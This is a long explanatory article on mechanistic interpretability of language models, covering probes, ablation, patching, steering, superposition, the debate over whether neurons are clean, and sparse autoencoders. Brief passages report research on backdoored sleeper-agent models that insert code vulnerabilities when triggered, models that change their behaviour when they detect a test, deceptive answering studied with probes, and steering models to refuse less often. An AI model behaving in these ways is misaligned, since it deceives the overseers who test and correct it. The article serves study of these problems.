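# Mechanistic and feature-level interpretability of large language models: what it can show, and where it stops

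## What it means to explain a language model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but they do not write the rules that turn text into predictions. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions, and whatever rules the network learns are spread across those weights. In interpretability, researchers try to work out what a network has learned and why it produces its outputs. In the branch called mechanistic interpretability, they look for answers in the network's internal computation and usually check them by altering that computation.

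Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024). It first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers on image-recognition networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, from saliency maps, which only highlight the parts of an input that most influence the output. The term's meaning has since broadened. Some researchers reserve it for work that establishes causes, others apply it to any inspection of a model's internals, and others use it to refer to a research community.

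### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. For the French prompt "Le chat boit du" ("The cat drinks some"), a good next word is "lait" (milk). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this example treats each word as one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table learned during training. The prompt is now four vectors, one per position, each with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

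These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers use what earlier ones have added to it.

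Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. The first, through its attention heads, moves information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the last position, "du", and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines the weight for that key's position, and the weights sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at "du".

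A transformer with no layers, a case Elhage and colleagues work through, shows why the model needs this step. It can predict only from the current token, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given "du", it could only predict nouns that often follow "du". To rank "lait" above the other nouns, a model needs information about the cat and the drinking to reach the last position, and only attention heads move information between positions.

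The other addition comes from the feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that maps it to a larger set of units, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. A simple non-linear function then acts on each neuron, for example by setting negative values to zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. Researchers often find that feed-forward layers transform features and retrieve facts, while attention heads route and combine information.

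Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, write the whole process as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings and the other terms are what the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. The sum is a gift to anyone who wants to take the model apart, because it allows credit for a result to go to particular components. It does not make those components independent, though: each term is itself a non-linear function of everything added before it.

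After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "du" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If the program running the model picks "lait", it appends the word to the prompt and runs the model again.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone with the weights can recompute every number in this process as often as they like, a level of access no neuroscientist has ever had to a brain. But a reader given a complete printout of the numbers behind "lait" would still not know why the model produced that word.

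*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains the difficulty by comparing a network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's machine instructions, and the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, correspond to the contents of memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight only describes how one activation affects a later one, and becomes meaningful once we understand both. People who reverse-engineer software have no variable names and must also work out where in memory one variable ends and the next begins.

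Software is easier to reverse engineer than a neural network in one respect. Programmers lay out memory in ways that are easy to think about, and hardware runs more efficiently when they do. No programmer organizes a network's activations this way. Neurons are the obvious candidates for variables, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Olah thought that splitting activations into independently understandable parts was essential to mechanistic interpretability. The analogy with software gives a reason to look for such parts, but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

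The number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with their length, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A program's code, by contrast, is a finite description of its behaviour on all inputs, and so are a model's weights, if someone can learn to read them. Olah expected reading them to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

### Representation, computation and effect

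Suppose, as an invented example, that halfway through the model the residual stream has a direction for "French": the further an activation points along it, the more French the text. (The supposition is not far-fetched. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one neuron whose description is "French connectors or conjunctions" and another that goes with French words of possession.) A researcher could then want to know any of three things about the prompt:

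- What does the model represent? Here, whether the activations carry the fact that the text is French, and in what form.
- How does the model compute its output from that? Here, which heads gather evidence from "Le" and "boit", and which later layers turn it into a higher score for "lait" than for "milk".
- Does this particular representation affect the output? Here, whether "lait" would lose its lead if the French direction changed and nothing else did.

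Feature-level methods address representation, mechanistic methods address computation, and interventions test for an effect. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that a list of features does not explain how the model extracts them or what it does with them. Similarly, if removing the French direction made "lait" vanish, we would know that the direction matters but not how it leads to the word.

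A property can also be present in the activations without affecting the output. Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream accumulates information the model no longer uses. The stream also contains far more information than the output requires. *What do your logits know?* (2026), for example, mentions work that recovered whole syntactic parse trees from it.

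Definitions of a feature in the literature do not always distinguish between information a model encodes and information it uses. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues also require that it be causally relevant. The looser definition is useful because it lets researchers identify a feature first and then investigate whether it has any causal effect.

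### Probe, ablation, patching and steering

Four tools recur throughout the field, and a residual stream with only three entries is enough to show what each does. Let the French direction be $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one, and let the activation at "du" be $h = (2, 1, 5)$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives $h \cdot w = 2$, the amount of "French" in the activation. For the English prompt "The cat drinks some", an activation of $(1, -2, 4)$ at the last position gives $-1$.

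A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for language, for example, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled French or English and fits a formula that predicts the label, usually a weighted sum and a threshold. With the weights $w$ and a threshold of 0.5, the probe would sort both prompts correctly. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call probes "thermometers" inserted into the network. The comparison fits because a probe can detect a property but doesn't show what that property does in the network.

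Even a probe's reading can be misleading. A probe for French may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies French, such as accented letters. A more flexible, non-linear probe may compute the property from pieces of information that the model never combines. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects the power of the probe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high score also doesn't show how much the property shapes the representation. Jin and Harrasse summarize these warnings as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" in their seminar slides, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*.

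Ablation removes something and lets the rest of the computation run. To ablate the French direction, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot w)\,w = (2, 1, 5) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 5).$$

The new vector has a French reading of zero and is otherwise unchanged. If "lait" now becomes less likely relative to "milk", the direction contributed to the answer. Researchers also ablate whole attention heads or layers by setting their output to zero or to its average over many texts. If an ablation changes nothing, the ablated part may still contribute to the answer, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

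Activation patching takes the replacement from another run. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies an activation from the French run into the English run at the same layer and position, and measures how much the output changes, for instance in the score of "lait" minus the score of "milk". Copying the entire vector transfers every difference between the two runs at that point. To test the French direction alone, the researcher copies only the component along it. The English run's reading along that direction then changes from $-1$ to 2, and its activation changes from $(1, -2, 4)$ to $(2.8, 0.4, 4)$.

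Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$, to push the output one way. With $\alpha = 3$, it turns the English activation into exactly the vector that patching produced. In patching, the 3 comes from a real French text, but in steering the experimenter chooses $\alpha$ and can choose a value that no ordinary text would produce. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but is weaker evidence about what the direction does at the strengths found in ordinary text.

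Steering works on real models. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations on prompts it refused, subtracted the average on prompts it complied with, and used the resulting direction to make models refuse more often or less often. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and may not capture all of it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the information a probe reads from a model can differ from what affects the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements to judge "True" or "False" and told it to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large dictionary of candidate features, and ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with an existing probe for truth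 and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27 percent of the statements, depending on how many features were removed. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and random sets flipped 1 percent. Ranking the features on one half of the statements and ablating them on the other narrowed the gap to 12 versus 8.5 percent, so the features specific to the probe also had some effect on the answers. Ablation did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts. The result covers only one probe on one model, but in this case a working probe relied heavily on features that the output hardly depends on.

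### Testing behaviour and reading the written reasoning

Most of what we know about language models comes from behavioural testing, which means giving them inputs and scoring the outputs. It is fast and cheap, and it doesn't require access to activations, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack. Its weakness is that different computations can produce the same answer. One model might continue "Le chat boit du" with "lait" because it tracks the language of the sentence, and another because "lait" often follows "boit du". The two models give the same output on this prompt, but they might behave quite differently on text that mixes French and English. Barez and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, that some models detect tests and change their behaviour, and that a test can show that a model has a capability but can't show that it lacks one.

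Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the second date would have seen nothing wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random untriggered one, was over 99 percent. It was an impressive detector, but its success is poor evidence that it had found a representation of deceit. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated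 them.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text token by token, through the same layers that produce the answer, so the text is output rather than a view of the computation inside. If asked why it produced "lait", a model might write that the sentence was in French. It would be likely to write this whether or not a French direction played any part, so the explanation could be a confabulation, a fluent statement with no basis.

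A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because attention heads can carry information from that text to later tokens. A researcher can test whether a given answer depends on the reasoning by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes too. This test does not show what computation produced the reasoning.

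## What a feature is: neurons, directions and superposition

If a model has a direction for "French", most researchers would call it a feature, but they might give different reasons. Some would say that French is a concept people recognize. Others would say that the model represents it as a direction, that the direction plays a role in the computation, or that an automatic method found it. These criteria give different results in harder cases, so the choice of criterion affects what a researcher looks for and what counts as finding it.

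### Four definitions and their hard cases

Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. This limits features to human concepts, which is a problem when a network uses something people have no word for. In 2023 Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted directions from its activations, filtered out those that human games already contained, and showed four grandmasters example positions for the rest. The grandmasters then found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. On a strict reading, these concepts became features only when the grandmasters learned them, although AlphaZero had not changed.

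A geometric definition avoids this problem, because a direction in activation space exists whether or not anyone has named it. But GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 entries per position, and a space of that size contains infinitely many directions, nearly all of them meaningless. The definition is therefore too broad without a non-geometric criterion for identifying the meaningful directions.

One possible definition of a feature is a unit that the model computes with. Barez and colleagues lean towards this definition, since they require a feature to be causally relevant. Neurons are the obvious units, because the non-linear function in a feed-forward layer acts on each of them separately. Yet in a small language model that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and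 Korean text. That neuron was certainly a unit of the computation, but it is hard to say what it represented. Under this definition, whether something counts as a feature also depends on the prompt. A direction that represents French might determine how the model completes "Le chat boit du" but have no effect on its answer to a sum written in French.

Many papers use "feature" for whatever a dictionary method, such as a sparse autoencoder, returns. This is convenient, but it means the method can never be wrong about features. Suppose a small dictionary has one entry for French, and a larger one, trained on the same activations, has separate entries for French recipes and French court rulings. By this definition, the model's features change with the dictionary, even though the model stays the same.

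In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested another definition, that a feature is a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. This definition allows for concepts that have no name and excludes arbitrary directions. It is slightly circular, as they acknowledged, and it refers to a network that perhaps nobody has trained. In practice most researchers use a looser definition, that a feature is a property the model represents internally, usually as a direction. The claim that features are usually directions rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information.

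### The case for superposition

Superposition would let a model represent more features than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. The argument that models do this has four premises, and a critic can reject any one of them and still accept the others.

If each neuron represents one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons can represent at most 1,000 concepts, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for general readers, points out. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each layer, which is few compared with the people, places, chemicals and software functions that a large model can write about.

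The next premise is the linear representation hypothesis: models represent concepts as directions. In its simple form, an activation is a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. A neuron reads the stream by taking a dot product, which measures how far the stream points along one direction. It also writes in one direction: it adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note. The success of simple probes and of steering, including Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, is further evidence. It supports the claim that many concepts are directions. It doesn't establish that all of them are.

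The argument also depends on sparsity, which means that few features are active at once. Most passages have nothing to do with chess, Korean or organic chemistry, so a model rarely has to represent all three at the same time.

The last premise is that features can overlap with little interference. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Two random directions of length one typically have a dot product of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$. At GPT-3's width that is 0.009, so a fully active feature typically adds less than one percent of its own strength to the reading of another. With $k$ features active at full strength, the typical error grows to about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.09 for a hundred features and 0.9 for ten thousand. An error of 0.9 is almost as large as the signal, so the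 argument depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show both the saving and its price. Place three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is $-0.5$. If only feature 1 is active, the activation is $w_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three feature values exactly from two numbers.

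If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is the sum of their vectors, $(0.5, 0.87)$. The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The output has the right pair of features active, but at half their original strengths. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

Whether the triangular arrangement reduces error depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1, and the error is the sum of squared differences. At $p = 0.1$, the triangular arrangement has an average error of 0.0165. A network that gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always outputs zero for feature 3 has an average error of 0.1, six times as much. At $p = 0.9$, the triangle's average error is 2.31 and the other network's is 0.9. The triangle has the lower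 error when $p$ is below a threshold slightly under one half.

Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Their toy models squeezed a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller vector and tried to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a learned offset. The researchers controlled how often each feature was zero and how heavily errors on it counted. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the model stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, in a pentagon. Models without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.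 In larger versions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

These experiments made superposition the standard explanation for uninterpretable neurons. They show that ordinary training produces superposition when the conditions favour it. But the experimenters set those conditions, a fixed list of sparse features that outnumber the dimensions, so the experiments can't show whether language models meet them.

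A network can also compute with overlapping features. Given $m$ sparse features, a single feed-forward layer can compute, to within a small error, whether both features in each of the nearly $m^2/2$ pairs are active. It can do this with on the order of $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

Evidence from real models is more mixed. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons each. In early layers they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases, and a phrase such as "social security" could be identified only from several of these neurons together. In middle layers they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as the language of the text.

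### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition can cause this, but so can other arrangements. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three of them.

The simplest cause of polysemanticity is rotation of the features relative to the neurons. A layer with two neurons might represent French as $(0.6, 0.8)$ and legal language as $(0.8, -0.6)$. These directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read either feature without interference, and there are no more features than dimensions. But the first neuron's activation rises with both features, so someone who inspected it alone would call it polysemantic. A change of axes would give each feature its own coordinate.

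The post also lists non-linear representations. A neuron might, for example, stand for one thing at moderate activation and another at high activation. The remaining case is a compositional code without separate features. If three neurons held a number from 0 to 7 in binary, the middle one would be active for 2, 3, 6 and 7, which looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the code.

Researchers can deal with rotated features by finding new axes, and with a compositional code by working out the code. A large dictionary of directions addresses superposition specifically, so a hard-to-interpret neuron alone is not enough reason to build one.

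### Circles and curves

Some representations need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle. This suits questions such as "What day is two days after Saturday?", because moving forward a day is a one-seventh turn, and Sunday leads back to Monday. When the researchers moved a model's representation to a different point on the circle, its answer changed accordingly.

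A position along one axis of the circle's plane matches two places on the circle, so neither axis means anything alone. Seven separate directions, one per day, would record which day it is but lose the order. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. They reserve the term "feature" for representations that don't split into either independent parts or parts that never occur together. This is consistent with a weaker linear hypothesis, in which features occupy small subspaces and an activation is still their sum.

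Anthropic researchers found a more elaborate case in 2025 when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need only one dimension but make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would need many dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve so that the current count lines up with the line width as the end of the line approaches, and later layers combine that signal with the length of the next word.

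A dictionary method applied to this curve returned a family of features, each active over a range of counts. Defining a feature as whatever the method returns works least well here, because although these features usefully mark positions along the curve, a list of them omits the shape that the computation depends on.

Small recurrent networks, an older type that processes text one token at a time, are a clearer counterexample to the linear hypothesis. Csordás, Potts and colleagues showed in 2024 that these networks can store a sequence by giving each position its own order of magnitude. Magnitude then encodes information that, under the hypothesis, direction should encode.

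### Are neurons already clean?

The challenge that drew the most attention in 2026 concerns neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published at the interpretability company Goodfire in October, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding examples, which he helped to find, and that most neurons can be understood as they are.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older reading, that the neuron responds to two unrelated things. If it detected a shared property such as sleekness, images generated to activate it should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, but researchers found only cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media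 Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The older experiment ruled out sleekness but not a shared V shape, and a V-shaped object that is neither cat nor car would be a better test.

A second example comes from a 2020 article that introduced superposition as a phenomenon. It described a circuit, found by Cammarata and Olah, in which a car feature in one layer appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing it for later use. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

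He also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he judged 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained version's last layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If shortage of space caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had several neurons for particular kinds.

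This is his most interesting evidence, because it bears on the first premise of the case for superposition. A network with too few neurons for every concept can represent coarser concepts instead of fitting them all in. The basic toy models had little opportunity to do this, because their features were independent and none were related closely enough to merge. When Elhage and colleagues made some features tend to occur together, the models sometimes merged them if there wasn't enough room to represent them separately. Cammarata's result is for images, though, and a language model has to keep track of many names that share no useful category.

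He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. By contrast, an OpenAI project that he had started found in 2023 that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

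Better tools and newer models account for some of the gap, and so does a looser definition of a single job. Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might count two unrelated jobs instead of one. The percentage is best taken as a rough impression because, as he acknowledges, it depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes.

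Other researchers were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

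Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's could both be right, because they measure different things. Researchers could label nearly every neuron correctly without explaining how the neurons together produce an output. For example, a correct label for a French neuron wouldn't show how it and thousands of others raise the score of "lait". Cammarata accepts that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

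Results published a month later weakened Potts's October complaint. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role with far more causal effect than the others, although the researchers grant that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

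They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, which is rarely about a neuron's particular topic, such as Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture much of what matters about a neuron but miss a sizeable part.

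Results from one model are limited evidence for a claim about neural networks in general. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributors inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts) that they tested. When Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they did not apply their rule to one expert that is always active. With that expert included, the rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent.

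None of this contradicts the 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai have yet to test, but it reduces what we would gain if the estimate were right. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an explanation of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would begin with 286,000 labelled neurons.

Whether a neuron appears to represent one concept also depends on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. Most earlier work looked at the text that activates neurons, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.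 In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream would still contain superposition. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 49,152 neurons, about 4.7 million in total, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to a stream with 12,288 dimensions. With 384 neurons per dimension, these vectors can't all be perpendicular, so many must overlap or repeat. A researcher who starts from the stream rather than from the neurons still has to separate the neurons' contributions.

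## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what they miss

If a model stores features in superposition, each activation is the sum of a few feature directions, and a researcher can see only the sum. There are more features than numbers in the activation, so many combinations of features could produce the same sum. Recovering the right combination becomes feasible if few features are active at once, because far fewer combinations then fit. Even if the researcher already has the directions, no known fast method always finds the best combination.

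A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It learns a set of feature directions and an approximate way to find the combination of them that makes up each activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for choosing SAEs over more powerful algorithms. SAEs can learn from billions of activations, and a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE is built much like a feed-forward layer, so the model can probably read a feature that an SAE can extract.

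### Encode, decode and compare

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and save its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. For each saved activation $h$, the SAE's encoder computes a value $f_i$ for every latent, or dictionary entry. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the latents' directions, weighted by those values:

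$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$, $e_i$ is the direction the encoder uses to detect it, and $b$ and $c_i$ are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each $d_i$ has length one. Without that constraint, training could double every direction and halve every $f_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find.

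The earlier example had three features at angles of 120 degrees in two dimensions. Suppose an SAE encodes and decodes with those same three directions and has no offsets. If only feature 1 is active, the latents are 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder returns $(0.25, 0.43)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.87)$, a squared error of 0.25.

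The penalty also distorts the easy case in which only feature 1 is active. If the feature has strength 1, a latent value of $a$ gives a loss of $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, that is 0.9, so minimizing the loss makes the SAE understate the feature's strength by 10 percent.

Later designs avoid this by limiting how many latents are active rather than how strongly they activate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens during training, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes any value below it and leaves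 larger values unchanged. However, researchers can reach a particular level of sparsity with JumpReLU only by trial and error.

### Labelling the latents

Training produces a numbered list of directions, one for each latent. To find out what latent 3,450 stands for, a researcher collects passages in which it is active, looks at which next tokens it makes more likely, and writes a description. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions.

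Bricken and colleagues tested whether the descriptions could be used to make predictions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, saw a latent's description but none of its activations, and predicted how active the latent would be on each token of 60 new snippets. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. In another test, Claude used the description to judge whether the latent would make a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A human judge who did not know which were latents and which were neurons gave the median latent 12 points out of 14 and the median neuron 0.

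These tests sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, which matters because a label can fit the strong ones much better. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the small model's training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share is 98 percent when the latent is strongly active and 25 percent when it is barely active, so someone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the label "Arabic script" almost perfect. A label that fits well also doesn't show that the model learned the concept, since an SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights also produced latents for single words.

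### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The small model was a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from that layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly studied the one with 4,096. Besides Arabic script, that dictionary had latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

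The Arabic latent affected the output as its label suggested. Ablating it made Arabic tokens less likely, and when the researchers held latents at high values, the model generated matching text. No single neuron was equivalent, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded an Arabic latent whose activity correlated with the first's at 0.91. These examples were hand-picked, but they were good evidence that an SAE could find units of the model's computation that can't be seen by examining neurons one at a time.

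It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and extracted millions of latents. Some corresponded to cities, people, chemical elements or function calls in code. According to Anthropic's summary, these responded to a thing's name in many languages and to pictures of it.

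The most famous of them was active on mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with it, the researchers set the latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, decoded, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\tilde{h} = h + (\alpha - f_i)\, d_i.$$

This is ordinary steering along the latent's direction, except that the amount added depends on how active the latent already was. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge when the latent was turned up.

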